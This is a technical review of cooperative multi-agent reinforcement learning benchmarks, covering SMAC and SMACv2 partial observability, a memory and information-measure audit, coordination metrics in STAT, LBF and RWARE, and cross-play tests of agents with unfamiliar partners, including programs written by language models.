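Predicting how well a team is doing is easier than choosing its next action. A trained team's battles may be very similar, so the timestep alone would predict the Q-value well. But the Q-values of a good action and a bad one can differ by less than the prediction error. In corridor, the average Q-value is 7.0 and the error is about 0.55, so the network could easily rank two actions in the wrong order. Low errors are therefore good evidence that the battles vary little, but weaker evidence that agents can do without observations.

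Hiding only some of the features shows which ones matter on each map. On 2c_vs_64zg, hiding all information about the team's own two units left the error almost unchanged, at 1.9%. On 8m_vs_9m, hiding the same type of information raised the error to 6.0%, nearly as much as hiding everything did.

### Random teams and start positions

SMACv2 is the redesign that Ellis and colleagues proposed in response. It makes memorised sequences useless by changing three things:

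- **Teams.** The game draws each unit at random from three types. A team of five can therefore come in 3⁵ = 243 versions, and a team of 20 in about 3.5 billion. When the two sides have equal numbers, they get the same types of unit.
- **Start positions.** In some battles, the allies appear at random places on one side of the map and the enemies mirror them on the other. In the rest, the allies start in the centre, and the enemies surround them along the diagonals.
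- **Ranges.** SMAC gave every unit the same sight and attack range. SMACv2 uses each type's real values from StarCraft II, but with a minimum attack range of 2.

On SMACv2 maps, an agent does not know in advance which type of unit it will control or where it will start, and a plan for a long-range unit is of little use to a close-range one. Ellis and colleagues trained an open-loop version of MAPPO on these maps, and it did not learn a good policy on any of them, even where normal MAPPO and QMIX won often. Hiding every feature also raised the error in predicting Q-values by at least 12 percentage points on the SMACv2 maps they tested, compared with at most 7 on the original SMAC maps.

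The open-loop failures are more convincing here than in SMAC because the map design explains them. They show that agents have to observe the battle, but not that any agent needs information that only a teammate has, because an open-loop policy could fail even if each agent could see everything relevant itself.

### Hidden information that only a teammate has

Ellis and colleagues call the stricter requirement "meaningful partial observability". A scenario meets it if one agent observes something that matters for another agent's present or future actions and that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer from its own observation. Hidden information does not count if it is irrelevant to the task, if the agent can work it out alone, or if nobody on the team can discover it.

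Agents in SMAC rarely need information that only their teammates can see. They can see further than they can shoot, and the two armies start close together, so an agent can attack by walking towards an enemy it sees and firing. In SMACv2, too, MAPPO did almost exactly as well as IPPO, so access to the full state during training helped little.

The extended partial observability challenge adds meaningful hidden information to SMACv2. Six agents fight five enemies. The first agent to see an enemy continues to see it as normal. For each of the other agents, a single random draw succeeds with probability p. If the draw fails, the agent can't see that enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range.

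Once an enemy has come within everyone's sight range, the average number of agents that can see it is

1 + 5p,

which is six for p = 1, 3.5 for p = 0.5 and one for p = 0. To concentrate their fire, the agents have to work out from one another's behaviour which enemies are there, because they have no way to send messages.

Ellis and colleagues also removed the action mask, so an impossible attack now does nothing. With the mask, there was little difference between p = 0 and p = 1. They think the mask encouraged agents to put a high probability on attacking, since the game would allow an attack only when it was possible. The difference was also small in five-against-five battles, probably because the agents were still struggling with more basic skills, so the challenge gives them a sixth unit.

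With these changes, teams came close to solving some of the maps at p = 1 but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0. The results for p = 0.5 were close to those for p = 0. Agents still share few targets at p = 0.5. On average, 3.5 of the six agents can see each enemy, but if each is equally likely to spot an enemy first, two particular agents both see it only a third of the time.

The gap between p = 1 and p = 0 is direct evidence that hiding enemies makes the battles harder, but it may overstate the value of information. Ellis and colleagues describe p = 0 as the case in which only the first agent to see an enemy can target it. If agents cannot hit enemies they cannot see, the team also loses firepower, which communication would not restore. Letting the agents exchange messages freely at p = 0 would separate the two effects, because any remaining gap would have to come from the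 lost firepower.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

A Dec-POMDP can also require agents to remember things they no longer see. In their 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues trained agents with and without memory to find out how often benchmarks require this. The 37 scenarios include two versions of Overcooked and two kinds of SMAX battle: fixed maps modelled on SMAC and random battles modelled on SMACv2.

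The memory-based agents had recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from one timestep to the next, and the reactive agents had feed-forward networks. Tessera and colleagues trained both kinds with IPPO and MAPPO, except in the original Overcooked. There, every agent already sees the whole kitchen, and they used only IPPO. They ran each combination with ten seeds, gave every agent its own network, and tuned some settings for each scenario.

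The memory gap is the difference in average return J between two runs with the same seed and algorithm:

Δ = J(with memory) − J(without memory).

The audit counts memory as helpful if this gap is positive and statistically significant and the memory-based agents' actions depend on their history. The second condition is meant to rule out cases where the recurrent network did better for another reason.

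The audit measures such dependence with conditional mutual information, I(X ; Y | Z), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y once Z is known. Suppose that, given Z, an agent is equally likely to wait or move, which is one bit of uncertainty. If also knowing X lets us predict its choice correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so X supplies 0.53 bits. The audit divides each measure by the uncertainty before X was known, which gives a score from 0 to 1, in this case 0.53.

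In the formulas below, mᵢ stands for agent i's past observations and actions, oᵢ for its current observation and aᵢ for its current action.

- History–action relevance, I(mᵢ ; aᵢ | oᵢ), measures how much an agent's past helps to predict its action beyond what its current observation reveals.
- Private information flow, I(mᵢ, oᵢ ; aⱼ | mⱼ, oⱼ), measures how much agent i's past and present observations help to predict agent j's action, beyond everything that j itself has seen and done.
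- Action–action coupling, I(aᵢ ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ), measures how closely two agents' actions go together at the same timestep once we know what both currently see.
- Directed action information, (1/T) Σ I(mᵢ ; aⱼ | mⱼ), measures how much agent i's past helps to predict agent j's next action beyond j's own past. The sum runs over the T timesteps of an episode.

As in the test for transfer entropy, the audit recalculates every measure on shuffled data to see what chance would produce. It shuffles each agent's actions within an episode, which preserves how often the agent takes each action but not the order. A result counts only if it is higher than the average for the shuffled data. Within each run, Tessera and colleagues take the agent with the highest value, and a scenario passes if any combination of algorithm and network passes.

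### Results by environment

The table shows how many scenarios in each environment met each criterion.

| Environment | Scenarios | Memory helped | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, SMAC-style maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
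| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios. At the 5% significance level, chance would produce about two such results, so most of the 16 improvements are probably real. The agents' actions seemed to depend on history to some extent in all 37 scenarios, but in more than half this dependence brought no reliable improvement. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the current observation is often enough for a high return.

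However, the memory gap also reflects the difficulty of training a recurrent network. In one layout of the original Overcooked, the memory-based agents scored 220 points, or 11 soups, less than the reactive ones. They had the same observations and could have ignored their memory, so the loss must have come from training. A loss that large could hide a modest benefit from memory. The absence of a memory gap therefore shows that these algorithms gained nothing from memory overall, but a better-trained team might still benefit.

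Tessera and colleagues give a similar warning about all their measures. The measures describe what IPPO and MAPPO agents learned to do. A different algorithm could give different results in the same scenario, so the measures don't show what the scenario requires of every successful team.

### What the information measures can detect

Beating the shuffled data is a low bar. If random errors were equally likely in either direction, an estimate would beat the shuffled average about half the time even when there was no real dependence. With four independent combinations of algorithm and network, at least one would beat it 15 times out of 16. Several environments still failed some criteria, so the errors evidently don't behave that simply. Even so, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

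Private information flow has a more basic problem, which is that its true value is zero for every team with decentralised execution, even when the team's members have very different information. During play, each agent chooses its action using only its own past and current observation. These determine the exact probabilities of agent j's actions, so nothing a teammate has seen can improve the prediction.

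A reactive agent has no memory, so its true history–action relevance is zero, but estimates are often well above that. For an ant-like robot in MaBrax, reactive IPPO agents scored 0.46 for history–action relevance and 0.50 for private information flow. In four of the five original Overcooked layouts, reactive agents had higher estimated history–action relevance than memory-based ones.

The likely cause is that, with limited data, the estimator cannot fully account for a long list of observations. The agent's past, or a teammate's observation, then supplies some of the information it missed. Shuffling does not correct this error, because it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations, which is the link the estimator only partly captures. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates have errors of this general kind and advise against using them as strict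 pass-or-fail tests.

They regard Overcooked as a successful check of private information flow. This flow appeared in one of five layouts in the original game and nine of 11 in Overcooked V2, whose designers deliberately hid information from teammates. Since the true value is zero in both versions, the difference more likely means that the estimate responds when teammates see different things. It does not show that teammates need each other's information.

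Same-step coupling should also be zero for reactive agents, whose actions depend only on observations that the formula already accounts for. Memory-based agents can have nonzero coupling, for instance if both remember whose turn it is to enter a corridor. But if one agent always goes left and the other always goes right, they follow a rigid convention with zero coupling, because neither action is uncertain. The audit's abstract says that coordination frequently relies on "brittle, synchronous action coupling", but in the original Overcooked, where all five layouts passed, coupling accounted for only about 1–2% of the remaining uncertainty about an agent's action.

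The true value of directed action information can be positive because the measure does not condition on agent j's current observation, which can carry the effects of a teammate's past actions. But a positive value does not prove influence. If agent i sees an enemy approaching one step before agent j does, i's past will help predict j's retreat even if i did nothing to cause it.

### Memory in fixed and random battles

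Memory helped on all nine SMAX maps modelled on the original SMAC, which seems surprising because open-loop agents had won often on many SMAC maps. The maximum return in SMAX is 2.

| Map | Open-loop agents in SMAC | Memory gap in SMAX |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | As good as normal agents | 1.24 |
| 3s5z | As good as normal agents | 1.17 |
| 5m_vs_6m | Could not learn | 0.36 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Could not learn | 0.34 |
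| 6h_vs_8z | Could not learn | 0.17 |

In SMAC, memory helped most on the two maps where agents could do without observations, possibly because a recurrent network can count timesteps. The open-loop agents were given the timestep and needed it to replay their sequence. A reactive agent cannot follow a memorised sequence unless its observation includes the time, but an agent with memory can. Memory might therefore help because the battles are predictable. Giving the reactive agents the timestep would test this. If the performance gap closed, the agents with memory had been using it to count timesteps and not to keep track of enemies they could no longer see.

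Other explanations are possible. SMAX has its own simulator, so its battles may be less predictable than SMAC's. The gaps on the harder maps may also be small because both kinds of agent did badly there, which would leave little room for a difference.

Private information flow was equally common in both styles of map, appearing on six of the nine SMAC-style maps and two of the three SMACv2-style maps. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the SMACv2 redesign may not have increased meaningful partial observability as intended. But with only three random maps, a different result on one would have changed the share by 33 percentage points. More importantly, Ellis and colleagues introduced random teams and positions mainly to stop agents from memorising sequences. To add meaningful hidden information, they created the extended partial observability challenge, which the audit did not include.

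### Narrow channels in MPE

MPE is among the simplest environments in the audit, yet it was the only one in which every scenario met all the criteria. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the way its scenarios restrict information. They compared three:

- In Reference, two moving agents each see the other's goal and can describe it with ten different signals. The information is available at every timestep, and history–action relevance was the lowest of the three, at about 0.06.
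- In Speaker-Listener, the listener depends on a speaker with only three signals. Influence over time was the highest, at more than 0.15.
- In Spread, three agents must cover different landmarks without any signals. History–action relevance and private information flow were highest here.

Tessera and colleagues also tested the agents' dependence on observations more directly by adding noise. They expected reactive IPPO agents to lose more of their return in Spread than in Reference, because the current observation had predicted actions better in Spread, and the agents did. This supports that measure, although the test covers only two scenarios.

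The memory gap was largest in Speaker-Listener, at 14.8 points, but the task does not require memory. With three signals for three landmarks, the speaker can repeat the same signal at every step, and a reactive listener can move towards the matching landmark. Memory may have helped the agents learn a code or ignore an occasional wrong signal. The scenario therefore meets the criterion because of what the algorithms learned, even though a reactive team can succeed.

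A difference in training could also have widened the gap in MPE. By default, reactive MAPPO collected experience from 128 parallel games before each round of updates, while memory-based MAPPO used 16. Over ten million timesteps, the reactive version therefore had about 610 rounds of updates and the memory-based version about 4,900. Both versions of IPPO used 16 parallel games.

### Why memory did not help in Hanabi

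Hanabi is a standard test of reasoning about what other players know, but it met only one of the audit's criteria. Memory raised the average score by 0.28 points out of a possible 25, which was not statistically significant. Hanabi also showed no same-step coupling, which is less surprising because its players take turns.

Tessera and colleagues attribute the lack of a memory gap to the algorithms, which failed to make good use of their recurrent networks. An earlier paper by the same group, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), suggests another reason. It also found that reactive agents matched memory-based ones in Hanabi, and noted that the agents' observations included the whole discard pile. A player who could see only the top card would have to remember which cards had been discarded. The missing memory gap may therefore depend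 on how the researchers set up the observations rather than on Hanabi itself.

The same paper shows that recurrent IPPO agents can learn to use memory in a simpler task. In its Prediction Game, agents earn reward for predicting what the others will do next, and each sees only its neighbours' previous actions. In one version, two of the four agents follow a scripted cycle of actions, starting from a random point. They repeat each action for a fixed number of steps before moving on to the next.

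Suppose a scripted partner repeats every action three times. A reactive agent that has just seen action 1 cannot tell whether the partner will repeat it or switch, so its best guess is another 1, which is right two times out of three. An agent that remembers the last switch can be right every time. In the experiment, the memory-based agents learned to predict their scripted partners, while the reactive ones did worse. The networks can clearly use their memory, although Hanabi requires far more complicated inferences.

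The two papers report very different results for how much Hanabi agents use their current observations. In the 2025 paper, the information shared between observations and actions was 69% of its possible maximum in Hanabi and 22% in random SMAX battles. The 2026 audit reversed the order, with 10–14% for Hanabi and about 30% for SMAX battles with five units per side. The audit divides by the actual uncertainty about the action instead of the largest possible uncertainty. That change can only raise a percentage, so the drop for Hanabi must have another cause, such as the estimator or the trained policies. Both papers also ran a simpler test, training agents with and without memory, which gave the same answer both times.

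## Measuring coordination directly and with unfamiliar partners

Action coupling and directed action information measure coordination through statistical links between agents' actions, but these links can appear or vanish for reasons largely unrelated to teamwork. Researchers can measure coordination more directly by counting visible failures, such as two agents setting off to do the same job. They can also pair an agent with new partners to see whether the team still works.

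### Counting conflicts in STAT

Cardei, Landers and Doryab count such failures in *Coordination Matters*. Their environment, the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT), scatters tasks over a rectangular area. An agent picks a task, travels straight to it, works on it for a fixed number of timesteps and then picks another. Every agent sees the full state, agents cannot collide, and an action mask removes tasks that a teammate has already claimed or finished. The agents therefore only have to coordinate who takes which task.

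If several agents pick the same task at once, the nearest one gets it and the others idle for a timestep. An "assignment conflict" is a task that more than one agent picked, and "forced idleness" is the number of agents left idle as a result. If four agents all pick one task, there is one conflict and three agents idle, but if two pick one task and two pick another, there are two conflicts and two agents idle. Agents cannot choose to idle while tasks remain, so conflicts cause all of this idleness.

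Cardei and colleagues trained up to nine algorithms on each of nine configurations and compared every pair within each configuration, making 276 comparisons. In 121 pairs, the average returns were within 1% of each other, but 38 of these pairs differed at least twofold in forced idleness and 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts. With five agents and 100 tasks, for example, IQL and MAA2C had returns of 6,106 and 6,090, but IQL's agents were forced to idle nine times as often.

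Some of these comparisons are uninformative. In seven configurations, MAPPO and IPPO have identical returns and conflict rates to the last published digit, presumably because a centralised critic adds nothing when every agent already sees the full state. Some of the twofold gaps may also be noise. In the smallest configuration, DQN, which learns values for whole joint actions, had 0.093 ± 0.073 conflicts per decision point, compared with 0.040 for IPPO. The ninefold gap, however, is much larger than its margin of error.

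These differences barely show in returns, mainly because conflicts waste little time. In the largest area, five agents with 25 tasks finish about 0.17 tasks per timestep. Each agent therefore needs about 29 timesteps per task, so losing one timestep to a conflict has little effect.

An experiment with the reward supports this explanation. Cardei and colleagues retrained three algorithms with the reward

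r_train = r_task − λ · N_loss,

where N_loss is the number of agents that lose a conflict at that timestep. Raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the conflict rate by 22.4% for FDQN, a centralised Q-learner that splits up its joint action values, by 11.7% for QMIX and by 3.8% for IQL. The task return, without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% in each case. They conclude that return can miss real changes in how a team coordinates. The same numbers also suggest that conflicts are not what limits scores in STAT. If two robots that chose the same shelf blocked each other for a minute, return would reflect conflicts much better.

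### What changes as the problem grows

The table shows MAPPO's results in STAT's larger configurations when only the area, the number of tasks or the team grows.

| Change | Return | Tasks finished per timestep | Conflicts per decision point | Agents forced to idle per decision point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area from 25 × 15 to 50 × 30 | 1,291 → 846 | 0.330 → 0.174 | 0.127 → 0.089 | 0.158 → 0.107 |
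| Tasks from 25 to 100 | 846 → 5,974 | 0.174 → 0.197 | 0.089 → 0.029 | 0.107 → 0.036 |
| Agents from 5 to 9 | 846 → 908 | 0.174 → 0.265 | 0.089 → 0.181 | 0.107 → 0.241 |

Enlarging the area lowered the return by a third because the agents travelled further. Conflicts became less frequent, but a researcher who saw only the returns could easily mistake the drop for a coordination problem.

With more tasks, the team could earn more, so the return rose. The total number of conflicts generally rose too, because the agents made more choices, but each choice was less likely to cause a conflict.

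Only enlarging the team made coordination clearly harder. With 80% more agents, the team finished about 50% more tasks per timestep, and its conflict rate doubled. The IQL results show why it helps to count idle agents as well as conflicts. With nine agents, IQL's conflict rate hardly changed (0.164 to 0.173), but the number of agents forced to idle almost doubled, from 0.33 to 0.62 per decision point, because more agents were crowding onto the same contested tasks.

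### The same approach in foraging and warehouses

Cardei and colleagues counted failed attempts to lift food in LBF. On a fully visible 8 × 8 grid where both agents had to lift every item together, MAPPO and IQL had returns of 0.98 and 0.99, but 53% of MAPPO's attempts failed, compared with 19% of IQL's.

Most of these failures were probably harmless. Only 3% of MAPPO's attempts had both agents in position but only one trying to lift. In the other failures, the agents next to the food were not strong enough, which in this scenario means that one had arrived first and was trying to lift while it waited for the other. IQL's team did clear the grid faster, in about 10 timesteps compared with about 12 for MAPPO's. The return does not show this because the food is worth the same whenever the team collects it.

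None of the four algorithms mistimed more than 6% of its lift attempts in any of the four LBF scenarios. Even QMIX, which scored only 0.03 with three agents on a fully visible grid, mistimed just 1%. Trained agents in LBF, which is labelled "coordination", do not seem to find it hard to act at the same moment, but they may still find it hard to get the right agents to the same food.

Results on RWARE show that a low failure count can be misleading. The next table gives deliveries per episode, with 95% confidence intervals, and the share of forward moves blocked by another robot or an obstacle.

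| Scenario | MAPPO deliveries | IPPO deliveries | MAPPO blocked moves | IPPO blocked moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny map, 2 robots | 3.4 ± 5.1 | 2.7 ± 1.7 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Tiny map, 4 robots | 4.7 ± 6.2 | 18.5 ± 12.7 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Small map, 4 robots | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 1.9 | 0.2% | 2.3% |

On the small map, MAPPO's robots almost never got in each other's way, but they delivered almost nothing. They chose to do nothing 19% of the time, with an interval of ±53 percentage points. Those figures would result if the robots stood still about 95% of the time in one run and hardly ever in the other four.

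With four robots, IPPO delivered more than MAPPO, which reverses the 2020 ranking, although the intervals overlap on the tiny map but not on the small one. Both algorithms also did far worse than in 2020, and IPPO's 2.7 deliveries on the small map are about a seventh of its earlier score. Both studies trained for 40 million timesteps, so training length is an unlikely cause. The tuning differed, since Papoudakis and colleagues searched for good RWARE settings, while Cardei and colleagues used a software library's settings without tuning them for each environment. Cardei and colleagues also used version 2 of the warehouse tasks, which could matter too. The cause of the drop remains unknown. Because the teams had barely learned to deliver, the comparison is weak evidence about whether centralised critics help robots coordinate.

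### A benchmark that forces agents to divide the work

In STAT, sending two agents to the same task wastes only a moment. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Composite Task Challenge for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed battles that a team loses if it fails to split up. Each battle is built in SMAC and combines two to four subtasks. In a defence subtask, the team must destroy a group of enemies before they take a building. In a pursuit subtask, it must catch a group of enemies before they reach their base. The groups are too far apart for one squad to handle together, and the team loses the battle if it fails any subtask.

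The paper tests ten algorithms on eight tasks and reports the best win rate from any of three seeds. On five tasks, every algorithm scored zero. Its introduction describes the success rates as consistently zero, but QMIX won 100% of battles with two defence groups. GoMARL, which learns to sort agents into groups, won 97% of those battles and 100% in one of the pursuit tasks.

Results on simplified versions of the tasks suggest that current algorithms can learn to divide labour, but fail when they also have to give each squad the right mix of units. When all the team's units were of the same type, QMIX and three other algorithms reached a 100% win rate with two, three and four defence groups, even when the enemy groups were unequal. The team still has to split four ways to win the four-group version. When the team mixed healers with fighters but faced equal enemy groups, QMIX's win rate was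 94% with three groups and 0% with four.

Li and colleagues offer the simplified versions as evidence that the full tasks are solvable. This evidence is weakest for the two tasks that combine pursuit with defence, because no algorithm solved them and they have no simplified version. Training length varied from two to ten million timesteps, depending on each method's code. CDS, which encourages agents to specialise, scored zero even on the easiest versions, so poor settings or too little training may explain some of the failures.

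Three of the pursuit tasks differ only in the distance between the two groups, which determines what agents can see of the other squad's work. GoMARL won 100% of the time when agents saw none of it, 0% when they saw the teammates assigned to it, and 19% when they also saw those teammates' targets. Less information seems to have helped, perhaps because agents had less to ignore. But distance can affect a battle in other ways, so visibility may not fully explain the results.

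### Teams that succeed without looking

Agents may also coordinate through a convention, an arbitrary agreement that they reach by training together. Tessera and colleagues illustrate this with the Prediction Game, which rewards four agents for predicting one another's actions. They trained agents with and without memory, and gave some of each kind no observations, not even of their own past actions. They then replaced two of the four agents with scripted partners and tested the remaining two.

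| Agents | Score when trained together | Score with two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory only | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Neither | 9.23 | 4.62 |

An agent with neither observations nor memory receives the same input at every step, so it cannot respond to what happens. A team of such agents can score 9.23 only if each agent almost always takes the same action and the others have learned to act accordingly. Agents with observations had little incentive to learn a more complex strategy, and their actions showed low measured dependence on observations or memory.

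The size of the drop fits this explanation. Each remaining agent has three others to predict. If it still predicts its old teammate correctly and guesses the two newcomers with a one-in-four chance of being right, it would get half of its predictions right and score about 5. The agents that could see did no better, even though the newcomers repeated regular cycles that an observant partner could have learned.

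When Tessera and colleagues trained agents with the scripted partners from the start, agents with memory did learn the cycles, but blind agents failed. Actions also depended more on observations and memory than before. Only the starting point of each cycle was random, but that was enough to rule out a fixed agreement.

Tessera and colleagues report that agents without observations also achieved "non-trivial" returns with several of the robots in MaBrax, where each agent controls some of a robot's joints. Unlike the open-loop agents in SMAC, these agents did not know the timestep. Part of the score on those tasks therefore requires no response to the other joints. Observations could still matter for walking, because a non-trivial return may be well below a normal one.

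### Pairing agents that trained apart

Cross-play tests agents with partners they did not train with. Usually, researchers train several teams with the same algorithm but different random seeds and then mix their members. For two-player teams A and B, the cross-play score is

½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ],

where J is the average return and A₁ is the first player of team A. If this is much lower than the teams' scores with their own partners, the obvious explanation is that they learned incompatible conventions.

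*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates another possible explanation with a button game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal. He could always be right by checking whether the number is odd or even, so the two don't need to agree on anything. Yet separately trained pairs failed when mixed, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob who trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner.

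To find out how much of this happens in the original Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues recorded games between agents from different runs and used moments from those games as starting points for training. Each agent still practised only with its own partner but now saw situations an unfamiliar partner might create.

| Kitchen | Normal training, own partner | Normal training, cross-play | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, cross-play |
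|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two of the kitchens, unfamiliar partners already worked together almost perfectly. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the others to unfamiliar situations and conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with unfamiliar partners. The result in Forced Coordination fits this explanation well, since the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring, it fell only from 118 to 71. Gessler and colleagues suggest that this kitchen has two equally good strategies, in which case some of the remaining gap could come from partners following different conventions.

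In the 2025 comparison by Papadopoulos and colleagues, no algorithm learned to deliver soup reliably in Coordination Ring. The layout itself was not too hard, since PPO agents delivered about 11 soups per episode there in the results above.

### Kitchens where strangers need to communicate

OvercookedV2 gives agents something they have to tell each other. The recipe is random, only agents near an indicator can see it, and each agent sees only part of the kitchen. Starting positions can be random too. The new layouts pose three kinds of problem:

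- In Grounded Coordination, an agent can reveal the recipe to its partner by pressing a button, which costs points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the agents learn whether each delivery was right and can use this to work out a code during the game.
- In Demo Cook, an agent has to infer the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot.

Gessler and colleagues tested ordinary training, training from varied starting states, and two methods designed for unfamiliar partners. Other-Play shuffles interchangeable features during training, here the ingredients, so that agents cannot develop conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a population of other agents, including copies saved earlier in their training. None of the methods came close to eliminating the gap, and the researchers called for fundamentally new ones.

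By November 2026, language models had largely closed this gap. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked models to write each player's policy as a program that would work with independently written partners. A model had two hours to write a program, test it with copies of itself and revise it. The model took no part in the games afterwards. In the table, "best earlier method" is the highest cross-play score among the four methods above.

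| Layout | Ordinary training, own partner | Ordinary training, cross-play | Best earlier method, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra's programs, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 150 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 155 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 |
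| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 |

The negative scores come from agents that did not train together and repeatedly deliver the wrong dish. In ordinary training, one agent might learn to signal by putting an ingredient on a certain counter, but a partner from another training run would not have learned what that signal means.

Programs by different language models also worked together better than agents from the best earlier methods, so the programs' compatibility doesn't depend only on one model making the same arbitrary choices each time. The models probably did not rely on memorised solutions, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and the programs also did well in two new ones. But the models have general knowledge that agents trained from scratch lack, and Chirra and colleagues did not try to measure how much it helps.

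They also asked the models to maximise the score with copies of the same program instead. More capable models then scored higher with the copies, but the gap between these scores and cross-play scores widened. The instruction therefore strongly affected whether the programs relied on private conventions.

### Are different seeds different enough?

Ordinary cross-play changes only the random seed, but if two companies built agents with the same published algorithm, their code would also differ in many small ways. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences matter. They made 22 implementations of Other-Play for the cooperative card game Yokai, varying details such as network type, number of layers and learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded 11 implementations whose agents did badly with their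 own partners and mixed the agents from the rest.

The average score was 4.89 between seeds of the same implementation and 4.85 between different implementations, a difference well within the margin of error. For this algorithm and game, changing the seed is a good stand-in for changing the code. But all 22 versions came from one team with a single understanding of the algorithm, and independent teams might interpret its description differently.

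The study also found that a few bad runs can distort cross-play. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weak. If every seed plays every other, 18 of the 28 pairings include a weak seed. Wolski and colleagues therefore used each seed in only one pairing per implementation when estimating the error.

Agents that coordinate well with partners from other training seeds can still do poorly with other kinds of partners. In two-player Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues tested IPPO agents trained with an unusually strong incentive to keep their actions random. These agents scored 24.43 out of 25 across seeds, but 11.64 with bots trained on human games and 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Both kinds of bot scored above 21 with their own partners, so weak partners do not explain the low scores. Ordinary IPPO agents scored lower across seeds, at 15.63,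 but higher with the human-trained bots, at 13.60.

Training with a varied population does not necessarily solve this. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play and another population method depended on the procedure that produced their training partners, while agents that practised with deliberately delayed and inconsistent partners did not.

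Training together does not always create private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers trained from five random seeds did almost as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a team's score with its own partners whether it will work with unfamiliar ones, and have to test this in each environment.

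### When conventions are safe

Many teams never work with unfamiliar partners. If one company trains all the robots in a warehouse and deploys them together, it doesn't matter that they would confuse a robot from elsewhere. The Dec-POMDP objective is only to maximize a particular team's return, and an arbitrary convention can be the best way to do that. In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, ordinary agents scored 154 with their own partners by signalling without penalty. GPT-6 Astra's programs, designed for unfamiliar partners, scored 138 with their own copies, so a fixed team using them would score 16 points lower and never use their ability to work with strangers.

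This is a good reason not to treat cross-play as the measure of every algorithm, but it is weaker if the team can change. Replacing one robot with a newly trained model creates the kind of mixed team that cross-play tests. Unfamiliar situations can also arise without new partners. When human players left plates on several counters in the original Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues saw trained agents stand in corners or repeatedly pick up and put down an onion. A fixed team could have similar problems if an accident left objects in unusual places.

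Partners can also agree on conventions in advance, as human Hanabi players do. Chirra and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 a written description of the conventions one bot follows, and the average score of the programs it wrote, when paired with that bot, rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with itself. They then trained neural networks through ordinary practice with an added incentive to imitate these programs. The networks scored 24.31 with their own partners and 21.69 with the bot. So a team can rely heavily on conventions and still work with outsiders who know them.

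Tessera and colleagues have a different objection, which applies even to teams that always stay together. They treat conventions as a sign of what a benchmark fails to test. A blind team can score 9.23 in the Prediction Game without modelling other agents, so a high score doesn't help a researcher find out which algorithm models them better, even though the team may be adequate for playing that game.

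## What published papers choose to test

Researchers usually test a new algorithm on only a few of the available scenarios, which they choose themselves. Their choice determines which difficulties the literature covers and can also determine which algorithm looks best.

### Which environments and maps researchers use

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, recorded how 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 evaluated their algorithms. The papers used 29 environments and 164 scenarios in total, but 37 papers used SMAC and 33 used MPE. The next most common were matrix games, with nine papers, and MazeBase, a grid environment originally built for single agents, with seven. LBF and RWARE were not among the top four. By the labels Papoudakis and colleagues gave these environments, the field had many results on large action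 spaces and non-stationarity but few on sparse rewards.

Nearly half of the papers (37) tested in only one environment, and 13 used only SMAC. The papers used 39 different SMAC scenarios in total, but a typical paper used only a few, and half of the scenarios appeared in just one or two papers. Some of these rare scenarios served a special purpose, such as testing communication, but Gorsane and colleagues found no justification for most of them.

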